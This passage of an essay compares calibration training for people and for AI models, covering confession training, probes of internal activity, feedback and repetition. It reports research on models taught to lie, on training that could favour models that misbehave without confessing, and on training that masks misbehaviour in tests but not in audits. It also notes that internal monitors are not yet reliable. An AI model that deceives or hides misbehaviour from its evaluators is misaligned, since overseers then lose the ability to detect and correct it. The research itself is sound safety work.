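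OpenAI's researchers agree that this is possible, though they don't rule out a gain in honesty. They noticed that the judge used in training tended to prefer longer confessions, which contain more sentences that could count as an admission. On some tests, the trained model also confessed slightly more often to things it hadn't done. A model that simply confesses more is like an analyst who lowers all her estimates after a course, and the remedy in both cases is to compare the change on good work with the change on bad work.

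The experiment with the weak judge also lacked a control, since the researchers didn't train the model on the same tasks without confessions. Marks weakly expects the model's confessions would have improved anyway, while OpenAI's researchers expect no change.

Marks's group trained models to report their dishonesty in ordinary replies. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% on five tests that differed from the training, three of which used models that the researchers had taught to lie. Training models to use a special part of the output reserved for honest statements worked no better. Marks also reports that such training has almost no effect if the model already answers the training questions honestly. Developers who want honest reports should therefore look for training situations in which their model currently gives dishonest ones.

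Organisations have tried something like confessions with people. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System generally protects American pilots from penalties if they promptly report breaking a rule by accident. But a manager who reads an employee's confession can't easily forget it when deciding on promotions. A developer can keep the reward for confessing completely separate from the reward for the task, so the lesson from people about not rewarding them for sounding sure is easier to apply to models. The rewards are no longer separate if developers then use the confessions to train away the behaviour they reveal. ML Safety Newsletter warns that such training could favour both models that behave and models that misbehave without confessing.

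### Correcting a model from outside

If an analyst learns that her manager subtracts 20 points from all her confidence estimates, she can start adding 20. A model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed won't compensate like this, so a developer can rescale its confidence automatically while the model and the work stay the same. The developer may also be able to estimate the chance of success from the model's internal activity instead of its stated confidence.

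Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, compared rescaling with internal readings. They ran three small open models as agents, with up to ten turns to complete tasks in a Linux command shell, an SQL database or Python. Their simplest method averaged the probabilities the model had given to the tokens it wrote, then converted that average into an estimated chance of success using a formula fitted to other runs.

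Their most successful method was a probe. It recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each action, averaged these recordings over the run, compressed the average to 64 numbers, and used those to predict success. The table shows three of the nine combinations of model and task. The third column is the Brier score from predicting the model's overall success rate for every run.

| Model and task | Success rate | Brier score: success rate only | Rescaled probabilities | Probe | Calibration error: rescaled → probe | AUC: rescaled → probe |
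|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 36% | 0.229 | 0.230 | 0.179 | 0.002 → 0.040 | 0.52 → 0.78 |
| Qwen 14B, database | 71% | 0.205 | 0.197 | 0.144 | 0.018 → 0.055 | 0.62 → 0.84 |
| Qwen 7B, shell | 30% | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.190 | 0.052 → 0.048 | 0.51 → 0.70 |

DeepSeek's rescaled probabilities on Python were almost perfectly calibrated but almost useless for telling successful runs from failures. They scored no better than assigning 36% to every run. The probe had a higher calibration error, but it could distinguish many of the successes from the failures. Across all nine combinations, AUC averaged 0.55 for the rescaled probabilities and 0.76 for the probe, although the rescaled probabilities had the lower calibration error in five of them.

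Much of that gain doesn't require access to the model's internal activity. A third method, which used 48 features of the token probabilities, such as how they changed during the run, had an average AUC of 0.70. Mammen and colleagues fitted and tested each method on the same kind of task, so their results don't show whether a probe would work on new kinds. They also didn't test whether a probe would beat the agents' own stated confidence.

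Probes don't always do well. Damani and colleagues fitted one to a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The probe's AUC was only 0.55 on the two-paragraph questions and 0.53 on other subjects, compared with 0.69 and 0.68 for RLCR's stated confidence. The average probability of the answer's tokens did better than either on the two-paragraph questions, with an AUC of 0.72. Its calibration error was 0.36, but rescaling could probably have removed most of that. On mathematics, its AUC was 0.52.

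A developer with a record of outcomes can therefore calibrate a model easily, but improving its discrimination is harder. The same is true for a manager who keeps records, except that the manager has fewer outcomes to work with and the worker can respond to the correction. Developers thus have less reason to give models the kind of training that mainly teaches people to relabel their confidence, and more reason to use what Stone and Opel called environmental feedback, or anything else that helps separate good work from bad. Xi and colleagues' results suggest that calibration training is still worthwhile for unfamiliar work.

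Internal readings may also become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, because a reviewer who estimates the chance of success from written reasoning would have less evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

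### Feedback, repetition and memory

Models can also receive far more feedback than people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees answered 2,200 questions over 11 sessions, while Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions. The trainees needed less because a single calibration graph could show them what was wrong, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model only a number for each response.

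The larger volume of feedback seems to improve models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones (discrimination), which feedback rarely did for people. Haddara and Rahnev's volunteers got no better at this in seven days, whereas AUC, which measures discrimination, rose in most of the experiments that trained models to state their confidence. The finding in people that feedback improves calibration but not discrimination is therefore a poor guide to models. Some of the models' gain may come from using the consistency of their answers as a clue to correctness, which fails when a model repeats an error.

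A developer can ask a model the same question many times without showing it its earlier answers. People remember their earlier answers, which limits what they can learn from asking themselves twice. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess a set of percentages and later to guess them again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger when three weeks had passed between guesses. Even then, it was about a third of the gain from averaging in another person's guess.

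Damani and colleagues had their RLCR model analyse and rate the same answer several times. Averaging the ratings improved the Brier score only modestly, because the ratings for one answer were usually similar. Repetition was more useful for choosing an answer. When the model answered a question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence selected the right one more often than a simple majority vote did.

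A developer can also ask a model the same question many times and measure how often it answers correctly, which is rarely possible with a person. If the model is right in 70 of 100 attempts, 70% is a sensible target for its average confidence on that question. This slightly weakens the rule that nobody can judge calibration from one claim.

The theory behind scoring rules assumes that people want the highest expected score. A cautious person may prefer to report something closer to 50% than she believes, because her Brier penalty then varies less, just as cautious students leave questions blank. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the highest average reward, so the theory should fit models better than people. But it applies to the reward the model receives, and the rescaling step that He and colleagues identified had cancelled most of the difference between small and large penalties.

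A model also has no career to protect, so if it overstates its confidence to impress people, it must have learned that habit in training, where developers can try to remove it.

An analyst who was wrong on Monday can remember the mistake and be more careful on Tuesday, but a deployed model's weights usually don't change between tasks. It will be as overconfident about its thousandth patch as about its first, unless the developer retrains it or puts its record in the prompt. People's judgement improves when they see all their outcomes soon after the fact, but with a model, that lesson applies mainly to the developer, who has to collect the outcomes and act on them.

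Fixed weights make a track record more trustworthy in one respect, because all 1,000 patches come from the same unchanged model. They also make errors more widespread. An overconfident analyst misleads one office, but copies of a model share blind spots wherever people use them, so a company that has 50 copies review a patch doesn't get 50 independent opinions.

### Differences of degree

Most of these differences are arguably matters of degree, but they can still change the advice. People also sometimes fail on purpose and write reports to please their readers, and employers can correct the numbers people report. However, training a model with a logarithmic score that is harmless for a weather forecaster could teach it to give wrong answers, and managers have no close equivalent of a probe.

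The case for similarity is better for transfer, because training often carries over narrowly for both people and models. Neither Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training nor RLCR carried over fully to other tasks. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

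In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic trained older Claude models on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test of misbehaviour. The models then behaved better on the test, but not in separate audits. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. Training a model's confidence on questions like those in its calibration test carries the same risk.

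Other kinds of training carried over better. Anthropic trained models on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, and the models improved in situations very different from the training material. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

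These experiments tested how models behave, not how well they judge their own answers, but they suggest that how narrowly training transfers depends partly on what developers teach. The Good Judgment Project's short course taught general principles, and people who took it forecast better on new questions all year. A developer could test whether the same is true of confidence by training one copy of a model on scored questions alone and another on the same questions plus explanations of when and why such answers go wrong. The developer could then compare the two copies' AUC on unfamiliar work.
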